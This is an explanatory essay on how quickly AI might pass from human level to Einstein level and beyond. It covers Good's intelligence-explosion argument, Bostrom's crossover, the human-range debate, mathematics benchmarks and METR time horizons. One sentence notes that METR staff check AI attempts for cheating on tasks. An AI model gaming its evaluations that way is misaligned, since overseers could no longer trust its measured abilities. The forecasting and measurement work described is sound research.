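# How fast AI could pass from human level to Einstein level and far beyond

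## The question and the terms it needs

*Takeoff* is the passage from human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to superintelligence. Human-level AI can do the cognitive work of an ordinary skilled person. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The speed of a takeoff is the calendar time it takes, which ranges from minutes to centuries in the literature's scenarios. This is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives, so two forecasters can differ by thirty years over the arrival date and still agree about what happens afterwards.

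"Einstein level" is shorthand for the level of the best human minds at original intellectual work. No test defines it. Because it lies between the level of an ordinary person and the level far beyond any human, it divides the question into two parts. Once AI matches an ordinary person, how long will it take to match the best minds, and how long after that will it take to far surpass them?

Both answers depend on how an author defines the levels. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect the definitions in use in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Survey researchers often ask experts about a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. Some forecasting models use a far stricter standard, requiring a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all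 cognitive tasks. That is fairly close to Einstein level, though an AI could equal the best practitioner of every existing profession without ever originating anything like relativity.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets an even higher bar for superintelligence. The system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. An estimate based on this definition will give a longer second interval than one that only requires AI to beat individual geniuses by a wide margin, even if both forecasters expect the same course of events. The paper also notes that current systems already exceed people at many tasks, so the first AI to reach the human median on all tasks will be superhuman at many of them. A real system can pass Einstein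 level in one subject while it trails an average person in another, which makes any single date for reaching a level a simplification.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The suspicion that a takeoff might be quick is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, first in 1959 and then, in the version that later writers cite, in a paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument goes like this:

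1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. The outcome is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition at step 4 is only implicit in Good's text. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He also thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is about what happens after the machine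 is built, so the error doesn't affect it.

Later work mostly disputes the move from step 4 to step 5. A better designer need not produce faster progress, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose, hypothetically, that a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a further gain of 5 percent, and each later gain is again half the one before. Every machine is a better designer than its predecessor, as Good requires, but ability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. If instead every gain is 10 percent and every redesign takes a year, ability grows steadily by 10 percent a year for as long as the process lasts, without an explosion. Good's premises are compatible with both cases because they don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes, so the interval can't be calculated from them.

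In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the problem in those terms, as a question about the growth rate that results when a mind reinvests its thinking in improving itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, lists four frictions that could keep the growth rate down. In many fields, keeping up the same pace of progress has taken more and more researchers. Computing power for experiments or data for training can run short. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. And some processes take time, such as training runs, which can now last three months or more. Chan and colleagues think AI-driven acceleration could overcome all four, but describe their evidence as preliminary and mixed. By "intelligence explosion"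 they mean an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. The term is narrower than "takeoff", which can happen at any speed.

### Bostrom's three speeds and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, sets out his three scenarios for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence:

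| Scenario | Time from human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | decades or centuries |
| Moderate takeoff | months or years |
| Fast takeoff | minutes to days |

The bands leave small gaps (a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them), and the moderate one is wide enough to cover most of the timescales under debate. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says that even the more gradual scenarios people now discuss take years rather than centuries.

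Bostrom analyzes the three speeds by treating the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as *optimization power*, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. He expected the effort to grow once AI neared human level, at first because much more money and many more people would go into the work. Later the system would reach what he called the *crossover*, the point after which further improvement comes mainly from "the system's own actions" rather than from the work of others. From then on, each gain in intelligence would add to the effort going into the next one. He also expected the difficulty to stay level or fall, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

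*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how demanding the crossover is. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves about 0.05 percent of its labour, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. A 10 percent improvement would make employees close to 10 percent more productive only if they relied on Google's products for nearly everything they do.

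The summary restates Bostrom's argument in ten numbered steps and finds it unconvincing. It considers the weakest step to be the claim that fast progress before the crossover will either become explosive by itself or bring the crossover close. Bostrom had also suggested that a human-level machine could improve abruptly by reading the whole internet or moving to much more hardware. In the reading group's discussion, someone asked why its builders would not have used those resources already, on the way to human level. Events have since supported the objection in the case of reading the internet. Developers trained language models on large parts of it long before anyone claimed the models had reached human level, so reading the same material could not produce that gain again.

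AI had probably not reached the crossover by the summer of 2026. People still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automated research were still too small to set off an explosion, though they thought newer systems were likely getting close.

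### Compute, algorithms and benchmarks

Estimating the length of the interval requires something to count, and the easiest option is *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, run it, or test research ideas. Compute increases with more chips, better chips, or longer use of the same chips.

Researchers also learn to do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency triples, the same result takes a third of the compute, or the same compute achieves what used to take three times as much. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product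 is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold gain in effective compute per year, though they warn that each factor is uncertain.

None of this measures what a system can do. Researchers measure that with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right. A benchmark covers only the abilities its tasks require, and its scale stops at 100 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent is clearly progress, but readers can't tell from the score whether the system has become 1.5 times as able or ten times as able.

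How fast AI improves depends on how effective compute translates into ability, which is an open question. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, a tenfold yearly gain in effective compute produces linear progress. If ability is proportional to effective compute, the same gain produces exponential progress. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

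### The constant-doubling formula

Suppose, to begin with, that ability can be put on a scale where "twice as able" has a meaning, and that it grows exponentially. Its doubling time *D* is then constant. Starting from ability $A_0$, the ability after a time *t* is

$$A(t) = A_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

To find how long it takes to multiply ability by some factor *M*, set $A(t)/A_0$ equal to *M* and solve for *t*:

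$$t = D \times \log_2 M$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings that make up the factor *M*, and each doubling takes time *D*. With a doubling time of 6 months, a tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings and takes about 20 months, while a thousandfold gain is about 10 doublings and takes about 60 months.

| Doubling time | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
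| 6 months | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |

As long as growth stays exponential, the estimated time is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the distance between the two levels of ability. If the doubling time is wrong by a factor of two, the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If superintelligence is assumed to be a thousand times human ability but is really ten thousand times, the estimate leaves out only 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of six months.

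Three unknowns fill the formula, and the published estimates differ mainly in how they fill them.

One is the distance between the levels, *M*. The explainer *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* shows that a short distance alone can make the passage fast. It uses invented dates, with AI at the level of a "village idiot" in 2050, an average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. AI goes from average to Einstein in one year without any acceleration after 2050, since the two equal distances take five years each. The interval is short only because the example assumes that human minds sit close together on the scale of possible minds, an idea Yudkowsky made popular. The distance also depends on the choice of scale, so "ten times as able" has no meaning unless the scale is specified. Ord gives the example of chess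 ratings. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line in Elo points, the standard rating system. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The present growth rate, *D*, must be the doubling time of ability itself. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 3.6 months, but using that figure for *D* is correct only if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. Where AI improves in distinct generations, Ord calculates *D* from the length of a generation and the gain in ability it brings. For example, *D* is 6 months if a new system arrives every year and is four times as able as the last, or if one arrives every six months and is twice as able.

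The remaining unknown is whether *D* changes when AI does the research, which is the disputed step in Good's argument. Passing the crossover does not settle this. Suppose that the AI supplies all the effort in Bostrom's ratio, that the effort rises in proportion to its ability, and that the difficulty stays constant. Ability then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. The doubling time shrinks only if effort grows faster than ability or the work gets easier, and it lengthens if the work gets harder. If it keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential and the formula no longer applies. Even a single change in the doubling time makes a large difference. At a constant doubling time of 6 months, a thousandfold gain takes 60 months. Suppose instead that AI takes over the research after the first tenfold gain, 20 months in. If the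 doubling time then drops to 3 months, the whole thousandfold gain takes 40 months. If it rises to 12 months because the easy discoveries have already been made, the whole gain takes 100 months.

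## How far apart an average person and Einstein are

The idea that human minds sit close together on the scale of possible minds goes back to Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and continues well past them. He reasoned that both men have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and differ far less genetically from each other than either does from a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

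The essay doesn't discuss how fast AI would move along the line. The blogger Scott Alexander drew out the implication in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, he wrote, then for all anyone knows it could reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. That timetable needs four premises:

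1. The brains of Einstein and the village idiot differ very little in design, and human brains differ far more from those of mice.
2. Evolution did correspondingly little work to produce the difference between the two men.
3. What was hard for evolution will be hard for engineers, and what was easy will be easy.
4. AI moves along this scale at a steady rate, or at least doesn't slow down when it enters the human range.

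The biology is the most secure part of the argument, and the comparison between evolution and engineering is much more doubtful. The argument also assumes a steady rate of progress, which people who use it rarely state, though the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the distance from mouse to village idiot is a hundred times the distance from village idiot to Einstein, and AI takes 30 years to get from mouse to village idiot. At a steady rate, it reaches Einstein in under four more months. If progress slows to a tenth of its earlier pace after the village idiot, reaching Einstein takes three years.

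The distance also depends on what the scale measures. In a comment on the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort it takes to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. She wrote that humans are obviously close together on the first measure, but that this is less clear on the second. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He joked that anyone could put Einstein as far ahead as they liked by counting how many times each mind had invented general relativity.

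Less contrived measures of accomplishment also show large gaps. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a project that researches the pace of AI progress, cites a 1957 study in which the best scientists in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These gaps are between people who were already good enough to enter the field. They may come as much from training as from raw ability, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about brains. But an AI has to cross them before it can do what the best people do.

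### Whether similar brains make for an easy step

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues against the comparison between evolution and engineering in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. An inventor whose first car can't yet match the slowest of them might conclude that it will soon be very fast, since the cars in the yard are so alike. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because someone has already designed a fast car, while the inventor still has to design one.

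Grace thinks less able humans may likewise be damaged copies of a good design. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them. The balance between the two would produce a spread of intelligence however hard it is to design a better brain. She adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, and that AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, which wasn't a sign of anything.

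Her reply removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing would be slow. She turned to the historical record for evidence of that.

### How long AI took to cross the human range at single tasks

Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed the world champion, according to Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Backgammon programs took about two decades. AI Impacts later dated several of these crossings more carefully:

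| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world champion | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best human player | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 years |
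| Detecting eye disease from scans | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | about 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 years |

The durations depend on where the researcher puts the endpoints. The usual end date for chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, which gives Grace's four decades. But winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest-rated human 2851. The endpoint for draughts is less clear. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* recounts that the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw.

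The jump in Go, which people cite most often as a sudden one, covers only the last part of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) shows that programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and improved gradually for most of the time between then and AlphaGo. Alexander once used Go as an example of a sudden jump himself, because in September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

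The shortest crossing in the table, three years for sorting images, also has the weakest definition of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) sets the beginner's level at 81 percent, the median score of five staff and friends. It sets the upper level at the error rate of a single annotator who had practised. Nobody sorts images competitively, so the limits of human talent at it are unknown, and the three years may cover only part of the range. The two medium-length crossings also have problems. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) found only that the program AlphaStar had beaten one strong professional. For eye scans, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing of about ten years, although its dates run from 1996 to 2016, and the crossing began near the level of specialists rather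 than beginners.

Even so, the board games took decades on any reasonable choice of endpoints. Whether a general AI would be as slow depends on why they took so long. Grace suggests that faster hardware may have driven most of the progress, and chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time the hardware doubles. Doubling the size of a human brain seems to help more, by about 300 Elo points on Grace's estimate. A brain of twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above the average, and because size and intelligence correlate at about one third, she equates this to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, which she then converts to Elo points. She calls the calculation very rough and each correlation in it problematic.

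About 2,050 points separate a beginner's rating of 800 from Kasparov's 2851. If chess programs improved only through better hardware, and computing power doubled every two years, a program that gained 60 points per doubling would need 34 doublings, or 68 years, to close that gap. One that gained 300 points per doubling would need 7 doublings, or 14 years. Real chess programs took 49 years, so if they gained only 60 points per doubling, better software must also have contributed.

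### Why the human range looks wide

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing and tried to reconcile them. He liked Grace's idea that harmful mutations might explain why people differ, but he thought it didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Alexander suggested that people may be unable to use most of their brainpower on something like chess. He compared the brain to a powerful gaming computer that a child's parents have locked to run only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one from blocks inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. Similarly, a poor chess player may be limited by a brain that evolved for other things, while a master has found a way to use more of it. On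 this view, the range of human ability is wide only for tasks that evolution didn't prepare people for. Alexander thought driving was evidence against this view. Brains evolved to see objects and steer around them, yet self-driving cars at the time had stalled at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that computers only appear to spend decades at a human level, because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average falls in the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it odd that the average would fall there so often.

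Alexander's last suggestion is that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range really is enormous. On such a scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that starts from zero and gains four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years, an average person 20 years later and Einstein 25 years after that. Biology doesn't settle whether the scale looks like that. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). Alexander adds that a wide human range would not be entirely reassuring, because if evolution got from apes to Einstein so quickly, intelligence may be easy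 to scale up once the basic design exists.

### Language models and Yudkowsky's concession

Each program in the table did one thing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue, which could only play chess, as its standard example of narrow AI. Language models do many things, so they are a better test of how a general system crosses the human range.

Suppose GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at about the level of the village idiot. On Alexander's timetable, AI should then have reached Einstein level almost immediately, or within a year or so on a looser reading of the scale. Three and a half years later, no model matches the best human minds at intellectual work as a whole.

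Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance, after a critic wrote online that the last few years had proved his chart completely wrong. He attributed the error "at least partially" to "youthful idealism". Some readers were puzzled because they had taken the chart to be about how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that his mistake concerned "how long it would take" to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and he did not retract the claim about the room above Einstein.

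He also argued that the crossing was still short by historical standards, at less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Five years would be about a tenth of the time chess took but far longer than a day, so language models have so far fallen between the two predictions.

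Defenders of the scale attribute the delay to how language models are trained. The models learn by imitating text, most of it by ordinary people, and this brought them quickly to an ordinary level. There is much less text by geniuses to imitate, so each further advance takes new research. If that is right, an AI that learned differently might still cross the human range quickly. This explanation keeps Yudkowsky's picture of how minds are arranged but gives up the assumption that AI improves at a steady rate. Without that assumption, the picture implies nothing about time.

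### Mathematics, 2025 to 2026

AI's progress through the last part of the range between an average person and Einstein is easiest to follow in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, two language-model systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That July, the research institute Epoch AI launched a much harder test, the fourth and top tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. It had 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

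The best model at the launch solved about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The gains came from new models, since more attempts by an old one helped very little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other run had solved.

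The correction accounts for some of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 12 of the 50 problems were repaired and another 7 removed in June 2026. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62 percent on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would mean it solved about 60 percent of the sound problems. Even then, the gain over a few months would be large.

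OpenAI's role is another possible worry, because it paid for the benchmark and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch kept private, along with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the other 20, so there was no sign that access had helped that model.

Going from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months is very fast, but it doesn't measure the time from village idiot to Einstein, because a model that solves 5 percent of Tier 4 is already far above an average person, who would score zero. The scoring is also more lenient than a mathematician would be, since the model only has to submit the right answer. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch asked problem authors to look at GPT-5.2 Pro's work, one found that it had used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, and another wanted a more rigorous explanation.

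On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a more ambitious result, a proof by an unreleased internal system about the equations that describe how fluids move (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). For roughly 90 years mathematicians had been unable to determine whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The proof constructs a case in which they do. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it, as The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains. A vortex forms, spirals inward and speeds up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. OpenAI says this proves two of the statements that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts as solutions to its million-dollar problem.

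About 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem together for 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's headline was *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but nobody had independently verified the proof in the days after the announcement. In mid-September, Clay still listed only the Poincaré conjecture as solved among its seven problems. A Lean check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one Clay asked about.

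Part of the controversy was about credit. OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had settled a related problem. Their result turned out to be about a different set of fluid equations, and OpenAI acknowledged that it came first.

A more systematic test gave a much lower figure. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help and on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, though it had just scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, where the answers are known. A larger budget might raise the score, and most mathematicians would not settle even one open problem in an afternoon, but the model still did far worse on problems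 without known answers.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because the problems come as text and a computer can check many of the answers. Physical skills improved much more slowly. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that in 20 years robotic grasping had gone less than 1 percent of the way to human level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, another older survey, rates AI as superhuman at poker and usually at classifying images, but below humans at most tasks that need dexterity. These assessments are too old to show how capable robots are in 2026, but the contrast fits Alexander's suggestion about uneven abilities.

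### What Einstein level would require

Every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knows. Nobody knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, but people had stated it precisely and agreed in advance what would count as a solution. Einstein had no such problem statement for relativity. He had to notice that familiar puzzles about light required a new idea of time, and he then worked on gravity for about eight years before he finished the theory. An AI at his level would have to find the question as well as the answer, and judge for itself whether a line of work deserved years of effort.

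The Erdős benchmark covers only part of this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents it as a more rigorous version of the informal practice of tracking AI by its successes on Erdős problems. The problems are unsolved, so a model can't pass by recalling a known solution, but Erdős has already supplied the questions, so the model doesn't have to come up with them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes closer. Developers would train a model only on what people knew shortly before Einstein's discovery and see whether it arrived at relativity by itself. This would be hard to do well because there is far less text from before 1905 than today's models train on, and a few later documents in the training data would spoil the result. Prompting the model with the right question would also do part of Einstein's work for it.

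Any test that counts discoveries may also give little warning that an AI is nearing Einstein's level. Towards Keeperhood (2024), a pseudonymous author, argues in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* that small differences in ability near Einstein's level produce very large differences in achievement. On this account, Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections but accomplished far more. A steadily improving AI could then score zero on a test like Hassabis's for years before going from zero to a pass in a short time.

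## How AI capability is measured and how fast it has grown

In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. Every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year would therefore take eight years to reach a ten-to-one ratio against an opponent who started level with it and never improved, and another eight years to reach a hundred to one.

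| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of the points levels off just short of 100 percent. Ord leaves open whether the straight line or the exponential better describes progress in chess. The gap between two players also depends on the scale. Kasparov's rating of 2851 is about 3.6 times a beginner's 800, but his odds against the beginner are about 134,000 to 1.

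AI as a whole has no agreed rating system. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the size or speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores don't form such a scale. *General capability* gives the example of a benchmark of scientific breakthroughs, on which the first few successes would transform the world and a higher success rate would matter much less. Lewis's objection applies to any single number for "capability", but researchers can still measure something narrower, such as the length of the tasks an AI can do, and how fast that grows.

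### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures their capability in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The hours indicate how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and an AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

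METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The AI makes six independent attempts at each task. Software scores them, and staff check for cases where the AI cheated.
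3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the task's length for a human, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80 percent, and it is always shorter.

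A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon in the following series is about 200 times the shortest:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
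|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

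The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last three from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives figures from METR's data file as of October. Between those dates, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which helps explain why the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test suite has too few tasks that long to show where such a model starts to fail, so the model's result is best read as a horizon of roughly 16 hours or more. The times for the longest tasks are also weaker evidence than the rest, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer and had estimated the others.

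METR addressed the shortage in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

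The 80 percent horizon has grown less than the 50 percent horizon among the newest models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4. The 80 percent horizon, which matters more to someone who needs dependable work, grew by a factor of only about 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference may be due to chance, and METR says the two trends have been very similar over the longer term.

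### Why the doubling times disagree

METR publishes several doubling times for the 50 percent horizon, depending on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, or about 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The often-quoted doubling time of about four months is close to the 131-day estimate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had earlier reported that growth had possibly accelerated to that pace in 2024. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but the original paper's main figure was seven months, for the period since 2019.

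Growth is faster over the shorter windows, as it would be if progress were really accelerating. But those windows also contain fewer models, and the choice of tasks affects the result. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. When METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, though the models hadn't changed.

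A more basic problem is that doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. An AI can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

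This could explain part of the apparent acceleration, since AI crossed the easy stretch around 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February. But horizons kept doubling every three and a half months or slightly less over the next year, with Opus 4.6 reaching 12 hours. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time over that year was about five months. So the easy stretch can't explain all of the departure from the seven-month trend.

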